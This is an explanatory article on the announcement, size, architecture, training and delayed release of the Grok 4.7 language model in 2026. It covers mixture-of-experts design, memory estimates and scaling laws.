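# Musk's September 2026 announcement of Grok 4.7 and the model that followed

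## What Musk announced and who makes Grok

Grok 4.7 is a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. It succeeded Grok 4.6 and is made by SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI. On 2 September 2026, Musk announced on the social network X that the model would come out in ten days, around 12 September. SpaceXAI released it on 21 September, nine days after that date.

Along with a date, press reports of the announcement usually gave the model's size, 2.1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They also repeated Musk's description of it as better than Grok 4.6 in every way, slightly slower to run and using less text. Musk had written all of this five weeks earlier, on 28 July, before Grok 4.6 was out.

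### The two posts

Musk gave nearly all the details in the July post, which Mullick (2026) quoted the same day in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away, Grok 4.7 to follow*. Musk wrote that Grok 4.6 would arrive around 7 August and would be "the 1.5T model with significantly improved SFT & RL". T means trillion parameters, and SFT and RL are two kinds of training that follow the first and largest stage. Grok 4.7 would be "the 2.1T model", released a few weeks later, and "better than 4.6 in every way, except slightly slower to serve". He softened the exception by promising "even better token efficiency", meaning that the model would need less text to do the same work. 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.6将于8月7日发布，几周后推出2.1万亿参数Grok 4.7* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home, dates the post to the Tuesday, US time, which was 28 July.

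Musk's September post read, in full, "Grok 4.7 comes out in 10 days". The wording appears in BASENOR's *Grok's Roadmap* (2026), on the blog of a company that sells Tesla accessories, and in Maren's *Grok 4.7 Is Coming Soon* (2026), on the site of CometAPI, which sells access to AI models. Vendors' blogs are not ideal sources, but the two quotations are identical and fit the account in Jin's *По всем параметрам лучше Grok 4.6* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Jin describes the post as a brief reply to Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, who had called Grok 4.6 an incredible model. The reply drew more than 2.3 million views within hours. Maren noted that it contained a name and a countdown but no technical detail. Reporters worked out the date of 12 September themselves because SpaceXAI had not published one.

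Musk's post dates from 1 September in US Pacific time. IT Home's story about it, 凤凰网's *马斯克预告Grok 4.7* (2026), is time-stamped 13:49 on 2 September in Beijing, or 22:49 on 1 September in California, and Musk must have posted before then. Counting ten days from the Californian date gives 11 September, which would make the release ten days late instead of nine. The press dated the post to 2 September and counted the ten days to 12 September, but the one-day difference is unimportant.

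The coverage merged the two posts. Jin put the 2.1 trillion figure and the "better on every count" line in the headline of a story about the seven-word reply. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* was more careful, noting that Musk had disclosed the figures earlier, but it also added a third statement, his August prediction that Grok 4.7 would surpass every existing model. A reader of such stories could easily conclude that Musk had confirmed the size and speed shortly before launch, when he had only set a date. The technical claims describe what he expected in late July, almost eight weeks before the release, so SpaceXAI had time to change its plans.

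### How the larger model became Grok 4.7

The plans had already changed once. On 17 July Musk said that a "2T" model would be Grok 4.6. By 28 July, Grok 4.6 was the name of an improved model with 1.5 trillion parameters, and the larger model had become Grok 4.7. 东方财富网's *马斯克称：Grok4.6将于两周后推出 Grok4.7将于四周后推出* (2026), a one-line item from the Cailian news agency, reports that Musk promised Grok 4.6 in two weeks and Grok 4.7 in four. It was published when it was still 24 July in the United States, so the change took a week at most.

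The "2T" and "2.1T" models are very probably the same model, with the size rounded in the first case. The most likely explanation for the new numbering is that SpaceXAI had a better-trained 1.5 trillion-parameter model nearly ready and did not want to hold it back for the larger one. Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, reported that the company attributed Grok 4.6's improvements to a longer supplemental training run, stronger engineering data and more reinforcement learning, without listing size as a factor.

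The renaming matters for anyone checking the announcement because mid-July commentary about a two-trillion-parameter "Grok 4.6" refers to the model that became Grok 4.7. It also made the comparison harder. Instead of Grok 4.5, the larger model had to beat a model that had just received several weeks' extra work.

The timetable slid along with the name. Four weeks from 24 July would have been about 21 August. The post of 28 July said only "a few weeks" after Grok 4.6. In mid-August, according to Newsquawk, a financial news service, Musk called Grok 4.7 significantly better than 4.6 and expected it in three to four weeks, so in the first half of September. The ten-day promise was thus at least the fourth schedule for this model, and the first that was exact to the day. Grok 4.6 had itself come out on 12 August, five days after the date in the July post. (Jin gives 7 August for that release,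 which was the forecast and not the event.)

### SpaceXAI and where Grok runs

Grok's developer changed owners and names while these models were coming out. Then called xAI, it bought the social network X in March 2025, which Contrary Research says gave it control of a continuous stream of real-time data. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that the combined company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in June, in what was then the largest initial public offering on record, and that the AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July. Many writers kept calling the company xAI into September. Since June, Musk's posts about release dates have also been statements by the chief executive of a listed company, which is presumably why a service for traders relayed one.

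SpaceX also bought Cursor, a startup whose tool lets programmers write and edit code with AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that Grok 4.5, released that day, was the first model since the stock-market listing and the Cursor purchase. It also reported that SpaceXAI had trained the model alongside Cursor and was pitching it more for coding and agentic work than for chat. In agentic work, a model uses tools to carry out a job over many steps, such as finding a bug, editing the files and running the tests. Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later, and Grok 4.7 just under six weeks after that. The purchase also matters when judging the evidence for Grok 4.7, because the first result on SpaceXAI's launch page comes from CursorBench, a coding test that shares its name with a product SpaceX owns.

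Grok is a family of products built on these models. It includes a chat assistant on the web and on phones, and a version inside X. Tesla also uses Grok as a voice assistant in its cars, as BASENOR describes. Grok Build is a coding tool, and Grok Bot, which SpaceXAI released on 11 August, is an agent for general office tasks. Other companies can pay by use to call the models from their own software through an API (a programming interface). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) lists Cursor, Grok Build, the API, other firms' coding tools and several cloud platforms as places where the new model was available on the first day. The list does not include the chat assistant or X, where most people encounter Grok. At launch, Grok 4.7 was a product for programmers and businesses. The claims about speed and economy matter most to these customers because they pay for every word the model reads or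 writes.

### How a language model is made and run

Musk's July post is hard to evaluate without knowing what its terms mean. A language model is a program that continues text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The model combines those numbers with its parameters through many layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the rocket lifted", the token "off" gets a high probability and "cheese" almost none. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. In the basic scheme, a 500-token reply takes 500 repetitions. Tokens are also the unit of billing. At launch, SpaceXAI charged from $2 per million tokens that Grok 4.7 read and from $6 per million that it wrote.

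The parameters start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them to useful values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. The training software gives each prediction a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The software then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal about language, code and the world but only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

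The "SFT & RL" in the July post are two further kinds of training that turn a base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), engineers train the model on selected examples of good answers and completed tasks, using much the same next-token method as before. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL suits coding well because a computer can check whether the finished program passes its tests.

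Musk was describing two ways of improving a model. Grok 4.6, at 1.5 trillion parameters, was to improve through SFT and RL, while Grok 4.7 was to start from a larger base model. More parameters let a network store more and represent finer distinctions, but Mullick rightly cautioned that they don't improve results on every task, because data, design and later training also matter. On the launch page, SpaceXAI described "a new, larger base model" and a longer RL run on harder tasks, consistent with the general plan, but gave no parameter count.

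The last stage is running the finished model, which engineers call serving. The company loads the model's parameters onto chips in a data centre, which use them to process users' requests. The usual measure of speed is output tokens per second. A larger network generally needs more arithmetic or more memory traffic for each token, which is why Musk warned that Grok 4.7 would be slightly slower to serve.

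A model that writes tokens more slowly can still finish a task sooner if it is more token-efficient, meaning that it needs fewer tokens to do the task equally well. As a made-up example, a model that writes 100 tokens a second and needs 12,000 to fix a bug takes two minutes. One that writes 90 a second but needs only 9,000 takes 100 seconds, and at the same price per token its output costs a quarter less. Musk claimed both slower serving and better token efficiency for Grok 4.7, so how long a user waits depends on the combined effect of the two.

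A setting called reasoning effort also complicates every such comparison. Current models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this setting, with levels such as high and xhigh, controls how much of this they do. More effort tends to improve the answers and nearly always uses more tokens, so a model can seem more capable at one setting and use fewer tokens at another. A fair test has to hold the setting fixed or at least report it. SpaceXAI's launch table mostly compared Grok 4.7 at xhigh with Grok 4.6 at high.

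### The claims to check

Between them, the two posts make five claims that someone outside the company could in principle check:

1. Date: Grok 4.7 would come out ten days after the September post. It took nineteen.
2. Size: the model would have 2.1 trillion parameters. Outsiders cannot count the parameters of a model that they reach only through an API, so this one depends heavily on what SpaceXAI chooses to publish.
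3. Quality: it would be better than Grok 4.6 "in every way". Read literally, a single clear step backwards on any ability would refute this. Read as Musk probably meant it, the claim needs broad gains and no serious losses.
4. Serving speed: it would be slightly slower than Grok 4.6. The test is output tokens per second under similar load.
5. Token use: it would need fewer tokens than Grok 4.6 for the same work. The test is tokens per completed task, at a stated reasoning effort and comparable quality.

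## What a count of 2.1 trillion parameters says about a model

Grok 4.7's parameter count is the most concrete number in Musk's July post and one of the hardest to check. A language model keeps its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices, and the parameter count is the sum of their sizes. A matrix with 7,168 rows and 3,072 columns adds about 22 million to the total. Anyone who can download a model can do this addition, but that isn't possible for Grok 4.7.

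### What SpaceXAI has disclosed

SpaceXAI has disclosed very little about Grok 4.7 beyond the phrase "new, larger base model" on the launch page. CometAPI's summary of SpaceXAI's developer documentation lists a context window of 500,000 tokens (the most text the model can take in at once), four levels of reasoning effort and a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, but not the number of layers or parameters.

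SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places the previous model, Grok 4.6, in a "1.5T-scale model family", which supports Musk's figure for that model, although the card has no section on architecture. SpaceXAI seems to have published no such confirmation of the 2.1 trillion figure. Its documents therefore support a count larger than about 1.5 trillion, but the exact figure rests on Musk's word.

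He is probably right, since he runs the company and the launch page fits what he wrote. But second-hand figures for Grok's size have been unreliable before. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion parameters. Musk later told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* described that as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That implies 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4, nearly twice DeepLearning.AI's figure.

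According to *Grok (xAI)*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, xAI released Grok-1's weights (another word for parameters) in March 2024, so anyone could see that it had 314 billion. The architecture section of *Grok 4.2 Reasoning*, the entry for a more recent model in Microsoft Azure's catalogue of AI models, reads "The provider has not supplied this information."

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold the details of a model's design. A rival who knew how many parameters a model uses per token, and at what numerical precision, could make a decent estimate of its running cost and profit margin. The design is also expensive know-how. A large total parameter count sounds impressive and reveals little, which may be why Musk is happy to post it.

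The most important missing number is the count of active parameters, the ones the model uses to process a single token. SpaceXAI has not said that Grok 4.7 is a mixture of experts, the design that makes active and total counts differ, but it almost certainly is. Grok-1 was one, and so are the other trillion-parameter models with published designs. A model that used all 2.1 trillion parameters for every token would also be very expensive to run relative to Grok 4.7's price of $6 per million output tokens.

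### How a mixture-of-experts layer handles a token

Each layer of a language model has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward network processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In a dense model, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

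Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a good example because its weights are public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the card published with the model, gives 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. K3 has 93 layers, and all but one of them contain experts. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster, describes what happens inside such a layer:

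1. The token arrives from the attention part as a list of 7,168 numbers.
2. The router multiplies this list by a matrix to get 896 scores, one for each expert, and squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1.
3. It adds a fixed correction to each expert's score and picks the 16 highest. In designs of this kind, the corrections usually serve to spread the work, so that a few popular experts don't get most of the tokens.
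4. It drops the corrections and rescales the 16 original scores into weights that add up to 1. If it had picked only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.
5. Another matrix compresses the token's list to 3,584 numbers, and each of the 16 experts transforms the compressed list in its own way.
6. The layer adds the 16 results in proportion to their weights and expands the sum back to 7,168 numbers. It then adds the output of two shared experts, which process every token.

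The next layer has its own router and its own 896 experts, so one token goes through 92 separate selections in the model. The name "expert" is slightly misleading, because training determines what each one does, and that need not match a subject a person would recognize, such as law or chemistry.

These dimensions show where K3's parameters are. Each routed expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, or 33 million parameters. There are 896 routed experts in each of 92 layers, for a total of 2.72 trillion parameters. The last row of the table is Moonshot's published figure of 104 billion active parameters minus the other active parameters.

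| Part of Kimi K3 | Total parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,723 billion | 49 billion |
| Shared experts | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Routers, compression and expansion | 5 billion | 5 billion |
| Attention, embeddings and the rest | about 38 billion | about 38 billion |
| Sum | about 2.78 trillion | 104 billion |

The sum agrees with the published 2.8 trillion. Routed experts make up about 97% of the model, and the model uses less than 2% of them for any one token.

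### Why the two counts answer different questions

The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the model needs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of Mixtral, a small mixture of experts with 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Mixtral needs about as much computation per token as a dense model with 13 billion parameters, but all 47 billion have to be in memory because the next token may go to any of the experts. The guide also links the total to how much knowledge the model can store. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but stored knowledge is much harder to measure than computation or memory.

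A developer can raise a model's total parameter count almost without changing its active count. Adding one more expert to every layer of K3 would add 3 billion parameters to the total and practically none to the active count, because the router would still pick 16 experts. With about 370 extra experts per layer, K3 would be 40% larger but use almost the same amount of computation per token.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a very similar case, a Korean model with 688 billion parameters. Its developers raised the number of routed experts from 192 to 256 but kept the number of active parameters at 33 billion. The dimensions in the report imply that the new experts added about 170 billion parameters, making the model roughly a third larger.

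Grok 4.7 may have grown in the same way, or it could have gained wider or deeper layers, in which case the active parameter count might also have risen by 40%. Musk warned that the model would be slightly slower to serve, which hints at more computation per token, but speed also depends on the chips and on how many users share them.

Other models allow a rough guess at the active count. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, gives 32.6 billion active parameters out of 1.04 trillion for Kimi K2, K3's predecessor. That is 3.1%, compared with 3.7% for K3 and 4.8% for A.X K2. At those shares, a model with 2.1 trillion parameters would have 66, 78 or 101 billion active. The true figure could easily lie outside this range, because Grok-1 used two of its eight experts for each token, and a 2.1-trillion-parameter model built that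 way would have more than 500 billion active parameters.

Even published counts of active parameters can vary depending on what they include. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives two legitimate counts for the same model, 3.31 billion and 3.75 billion. The second is 13% larger because it includes the input embedding, the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers.

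### Grok 4.7 among other large models

At 2.1 trillion parameters, Grok 4.7 is among the largest models with a known size, but the Chinese model Kimi K3 is a third larger. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives the sizes of several other Chinese models in *9 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"*.

| Model | Total parameters | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot AI |
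| Grok 4.7 | 2.1 trillion | Musk's July post |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | Willison |
| Grok 4.6 | about 1.5 trillion | SpaceXAI |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | Willison |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | Willison |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 304 billion | Willison |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | Willison |

The table leaves out Grok 4.7's main American rivals because their developers don't normally publish sizes. Willison lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as "size unknown". Nobody outside these companies can tell whether 2.1 trillion is large or small for a leading American model.

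Grok models have shrunk as well as grown. By Musk's figures, Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported in June 2026 that v8-small, a model with 0.5 trillion parameters, was handling Grok's everyday traffic on X. Grok 4.5 was based on V9, a new model with 1.5 trillion. So Grok 4.7 is larger than the models just before it and, if Musk's numbers are right, about 30% smaller than the Grok 4 of July 2025.

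This history suggests that size is a poor measure of quality. In its model card, SpaceXAI called Grok 4.6 "our most capable model to date", though it was half the size Musk had given for Grok 4. In Willison's figures, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, one point behind both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model is more than 60 times larger than Qwen. The index may miss some of what large models do better, such as recalling obscure facts. Even so, that difference in size is far greater than the one between Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.6, which is a factor of 1.4.

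### How much memory 2.1 trillion parameters need

Only the memory needed to store the model follows almost directly from the total. Developers can store parameters at different levels of precision. At 8 bits (one byte) each, which is common, 2.1 trillion parameters take up 2.1 terabytes. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.05 terabytes, but the coarser rounding may reduce accuracy.

Grok 4.7's parameters would take up 2,100 gigabytes at 8 bits each, or 1,050 at 4 bits. Nvidia's B300 chip and its successor, Rubin, each have a nominal 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so SpaceXAI would need at least eight of either chip to hold one copy of the model at 8 bits, or four at 4 bits. Grok 4.6, with 1.5 trillion parameters, would need at least six at 8 bits or three at 4 bits. On the older H100, which has 80 gigabytes, Grok 4.7 would need at least 27 chips at 8 bits or 14 at 4 bits.

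In practice, 4-bit models take up a little more than 4 bits per parameter. Willison noted that Kimi K2 took up 1.03 terabytes, about one byte per parameter, and that a later 4-bit version took up 594 gigabytes, more than half the original size. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 304 billion parameters, takes up 167 gigabytes. The 4-bit Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both average about 4.5 bits per parameter, probably because the developers kept the most sensitive parts at higher precision. At that rate Grok 4.7 would need 1.15 to 1.2 terabytes, slightly more than four B300s can hold.

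In a working service, the chips must hold the parameters and also intermediate results for the text of every conversation in progress, which can get very large with a context window of 500,000 tokens. Operators often spread the experts over more chips than the minimum anyway. *GC-MoE K3* considers K3 on 8, 16 and 32 chips, which leaves each chip with 112, 56 or 28 of the 896 experts in a layer.

SpaceXAI has not published the precision at which it runs Grok 4.7. Four bits is quite possible, since SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists K3 with 4-bit weights in the MXFP4 format. At 4 bits, the new model could take up less memory than Grok 4.6 did at 8 bits, despite having 40% more parameters.

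Memory is a separate constraint from computing power. Willison quotes the developer Awni Hannun, who ran the 4-bit version of Kimi K2 on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. It generated 15 tokens a second, which is slow but usable. The two machines have to hold all of the model's trillion parameters in memory, but they can run it because they compute with only about 32 billion of them for each token.

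### How much computing went into training

A standard approximation for the computing used in pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting what happens to each parameter. When the model makes a prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is six operations per parameter per token.

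Neither N nor D is public for Grok 4.7. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure form for the European market that also covers Grok 4.6, gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of the form's three ranges. If Grok 4.7 had 78 billion active parameters, as K3's proportions would suggest, and read exactly 10 trillion tokens, pretraining would have taken about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. With 101 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens, it would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁵, five times as much. Both are plausible, so the 2.1 trillion figure leaves the training compute very uncertain. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has become a significant part of total training compute for models like this one.

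### What scaling laws predict

Researchers use formulas called scaling laws to predict how much a model improves as it grows. The best known comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They named the model that they built from the results Chinchilla. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, the average penalty for the model's next-token predictions, so lower is better. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from too little training text. The researchers estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4 and B at 410.7.

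Raising N by 40% divides the second term by 1.4^0.34, which is about 1.12. The loss due to limited size therefore falls by about 11%.

But that term is already tiny for a model this large. The formula gives a size term of 0.029 for 1.5 trillion parameters and 0.026 for 2.1 trillion. With 10 trillion training tokens, the whole loss is about 1.81, so the improvement of 0.003 is less than 0.2% of it. On average, the larger model would assign about 0.3% more probability to the correct next token than the smaller one. Small changes in loss can accompany noticeable changes in what a model can do, which the formula doesn't measure.

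There are also good reasons not to take the result literally. The largest models in the 2022 study had about 16 billion parameters, roughly a hundredth of the size of Grok 4.6. All of them were dense, so they had only one parameter count to use for N. With K3's ratio of active to total parameters, a 40% increase in active parameters, from 56 to 78 billion, would lower the loss by about 0.01, three times as much as the calculation with totals. If SpaceXAI added experts and kept the active count the same, a formula based on active parameters would predict no improvement.

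More recent work on mixtures of experts suggests that extra experts help, though less than the same number of active parameters would. In its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, Moonshot found that models with more experts reached a lower loss when the number of active parameters was held fixed. Raising the number of experts from 32 to 48 times the number each token uses, a 50% increase, reduced the computing needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.15. A 40% increase should reduce it slightly less, perhaps by a factor of 1.12. If Grok 4.7 grew only by adding experts, and SpaceXAI's models behave like Moonshot's, the larger size would help about as much as 12% more computing power.

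Moonshot AI makes a bigger claim for K3, crediting its new architecture and sparser routing with a roughly 2.5-fold improvement. But the company changed the attention design at the same time, so the figure doesn't isolate the gain from having more experts.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than dense models do. A model overfits when it memorizes its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. The paper compared models with equal numbers of active parameters and training tokens but very different total parameter counts. In the largest pair, both models used about 1 billion parameters for each token and trained on 20 billion tokens. One was dense, so its total was also about 1 billion, and the other had 8.5 billion parameters in total.

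This could matter for Grok 4.7 because good text is limited, and developers who run short of it have to train the model on the same text more than once. Part of the benefit of extra experts may then disappear. It is unknown whether SpaceXAI repeated much of its data. The largest model in the experiments had only about 1/250 as many parameters as Grok 4.7, so the size of the effect at 2.1 trillion is a guess.

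### What a 40% larger total can predict

The 40% increase in 凤凰网's headline is approximate. It is correct for the rounded figures of 1.5 and 2.1 trillion, but the increase between the unrounded counts could be anywhere from 32% to 48%.

A model that much larger needs more memory at the same precision. It is also likely to be a somewhat better base model, if SpaceXAI trained it at least as well and on enough fresh text, though the gain from size alone should be modest. The extra parameters may help most with rarely mentioned facts, which a smaller network has less space to store. That is plausible, but the scaling formulas don't show it.

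The total parameter count isn't enough to predict how fast the model runs or what it costs, since both depend heavily on the active count. It is also a poor guide to how Grok 4.7 compares with models from other companies. Some researchers doubt that scale is the main driver of ability. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) argues that what matters is how a model accesses earlier text. In Moonshot's K3, about a quarter of the layers can access the whole context, the same proportion as in an earlier Moonshot model with one 58th as many parameters. This is evidence about how Moonshot designs its models, but the paper's prediction about how the design affects their capabilities has not yet been tested.

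Size should predict improvement best when the same company builds two models a few weeks apart with similar methods. Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 come fairly close to that, except that SpaceXAI also gave the new model a longer reinforcement learning run on harder tasks. Separating the effect of size from the effect of training would require giving the smaller base model the same reinforcement learning, and SpaceXAI has published no such comparison. The scaling research also doesn't support a promise as broad as "better than 4.6 in every way". Its formulas predict an average over a large amount of text, and a model can improve on that average while getting worse at particular tasks.

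## How Grok 4.7 was trained and why it was late

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within eleven weeks and reused a good deal of work from one model to the next. The company has described the training briefly and with few numbers. Its launch page for Grok 4.7 leaves out the problem that delayed the model, but Musk explained it on X.

### Grok 4.5: a new base and data from Cursor

SpaceXAI built Grok 4.5 on V9, the base model with 1.5 trillion parameters, and trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips. It also used data from Cursor, a code editor that can record what a programmer asked for, what the model proposed and whether the programmer kept it. Such records are much closer to the work a coding model has to do than most code on the web, which is already finished.

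The RL stage used hundreds of thousands of multi-step tasks, such as fixing a known bug in a software project, which may take dozens of edits and trial runs. Each such task needs its own working copy of the project and its own tests, so building hundreds of thousands of them is a large engineering job.

Economy was already a selling point for Grok 4.5, which Musk called "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", Axios reported. Opus is a line of large models from Anthropic. Three weeks later, Musk made a similar promise for Grok 4.7, and that promise is probably connected to the delay.

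### Grok 4.6: more training at the same size

AI companies often reuse a base model for several releases, as Deutscher notes in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). Grok 4.6 appears to reuse one, since SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) mentions no new base, only a longer "supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5's.

Supplemental training comes between pretraining and SFT. The model still predicts the next token, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. SpaceXAI used engineering data and a curated set of model-written texts on reasoning and advanced technical concepts. It also improved the optimizer, the procedure that sets how far each parameter moves after a batch of predictions.

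For SFT, SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 write the examples again. The examples were trajectories, which are full records of a model working through a task, including its reasoning, its commands and the computer's replies. The process has roughly these steps:

1. Grok 4.5 works through a task at a given reasoning effort and inside a given harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it.
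2. It does the same at other effort levels and in other harnesses, on tasks from science, software engineering and office work.
3. Other models check the trajectories for problems, and SpaceXAI discards the bad ones.
4. The new model trains on the rest.

This costs far less than paying experts to write long solutions, and it produces examples for every effort setting. The new model also learns from these examples how much to write at each setting, so the SFT data affects token use before any length penalty does. However, Grok 4.6 may inherit Grok 4.5's habits. The checks remove only the faults that the checking models can detect, and a trajectory that stops too early but ends with a polite message might well pass.

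RL can then take the model beyond its examples. For Grok 4.6, the RL tasks covered office work, general coding and narrower fields such as web development, computer-aided design and kernel optimization. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and the training software can score it on speed as well as correctness. SpaceXAI noticed that on longer tasks the model had started to test its work more often before moving on.

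### Grok 4.7: a larger base and much longer tasks

Along with the larger base model, Grok 4.7 got a longer RL run on harder tasks, which SpaceXAI describes as "weighted toward problems that take many hours to complete". It's unclear whether that means hours for a person or for the model.

Training on long tasks is slow because each attempt yields only one final score. A machine that handles one attempt at a time can finish 96 a day if each takes 15 minutes, but only four if each takes six hours. The training software then has 24 times fewer scores a day to learn from. Companies run thousands of attempts side by side, but the ratio stays the same. A longer training run may therefore have been necessary just to collect enough scores.

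Each score also provides less information. When a six-hour attempt fails, the software has to adjust the model for thousands of separate steps, most of which may have been fine. Some developers address this by scoring intermediate steps, but SpaceXAI hasn't said whether it does.

SpaceXAI also trained the model to work inside the harness of Grok Bot, its agent for office tasks. Deutscher says this harness lets Grok 4.7 split a job among several agents, which work in parallel and check one another's output. A model that wasn't trained in a harness has to rely on written instructions to call its tools, and it sometimes gets the format wrong or ignores a useful tool. Training inside the harness prevents many of these mistakes. SpaceXAI says this training improved the model's conversation and general office work.

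Reports before the release also mentioned engineering data from SpaceX, the parent company. Such data would be valuable because little of what rocket engineers write is on the public web. SpaceXAI did not mention it at launch. The model's score on EEBench, a test of electrical engineering, rose from 53% to 64%. The SpaceX data could explain the increase, but so could a larger base model and better RL.

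### Why nobody outside SpaceXAI can isolate the effect of size

The step from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 gives some idea of how much training can improve a model without making it larger. The launch pages for Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 have three tests in common: DeepSWE (software engineering), AA-Briefcase (office work), and a legal test from the company Harvey.

| Test | Grok 4.5 to 4.6, same size | Grok 4.6 to 4.7, larger base |
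|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 54% to 65.9% | 65.2% to 71.0% |
| AA-Briefcase | 1,313 to 1,577 | 1,546 to 1,657 |
| Harvey | 12.9% to 15.8% | 15.8% to 19.6% |

On two of the three tests, the gain from better training alone was about twice as large as the later gain from a larger base model and more RL combined. The comparison is rough because points usually get harder to gain as scores rise, and SpaceXAI used a newer version of AA-Briefcase for Grok 4.7. Grok 4.7 also ran at a higher effort setting on AA-Briefcase and the Harvey test, which makes its gains look larger. Still, five weeks of extra training at a constant size can produce gains as large as Grok 4.7's, so those gains don't show that size was responsible.

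The question may have no single answer, even inside the company, because size and RL can strengthen each other. In RL, a model learns from its successes, and it has none to learn from on a task it never solves. If the training software makes 16 attempts at each task, a smaller base model that solves a very hard task once in a thousand attempts has about a 1.6% chance of at least one success. A larger base model that solves it once in a hundred has about a 15% chance. The larger model therefore learns far more from the same set of hard tasks.

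In a made-up example, the smaller base scores 40 with the old RL and 43 with the new, while the larger base scores 42 with the old RL and 50 with the new. The larger base adds 2 points under the old training and 7 under the new, and both are correct measurements of the effect of size. SpaceXAI has published only the scores corresponding to the 40 and the 50.

Deutscher writes that the company credits the performance first to the new base model and then to the changes in RL. The launch page doesn't rank the two.

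### Musk's explanation of the delay

Musk announced the delay just as the ten days ran out. 凤凰网's *马斯克宣布Gork 4.7延迟发布* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet Bianews, is time-stamped 13:53 on 12 September in Beijing. Its screenshot of his post seems to date from 9:53 that morning, which was the evening of 11 September in California.

According to the Chinese paraphrase, Musk said the team might have set the length penalty too high in RL training. As a result, the model stopped too early on hard problems and needed a few more days to "brew". The Chinese word for "might" can mean anything from "possibly" to "probably", so the penalty was only a suspected cause.

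The explanation is believable. It involves a specific mistake by Musk's own team, which is more than most companies offer when a product is late, and researchers had already documented the same failure in smaller models. It also fits Musk's July promises of higher quality and lower token use. A length penalty is the most direct way to reduce token use, but too strong a penalty damages quality on the problems where a larger model should do best.

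Without such a penalty, RL that rewards only correctness tends to make answers longer, because an extra page of checking occasionally helps and is not penalized. The model can end up using several thousand tokens on a simple sum. In its 2025 report on Kimi k1.5, an early reasoning model, Moonshot AI described a significant increase in length during RL and added a length penalty to contain it.

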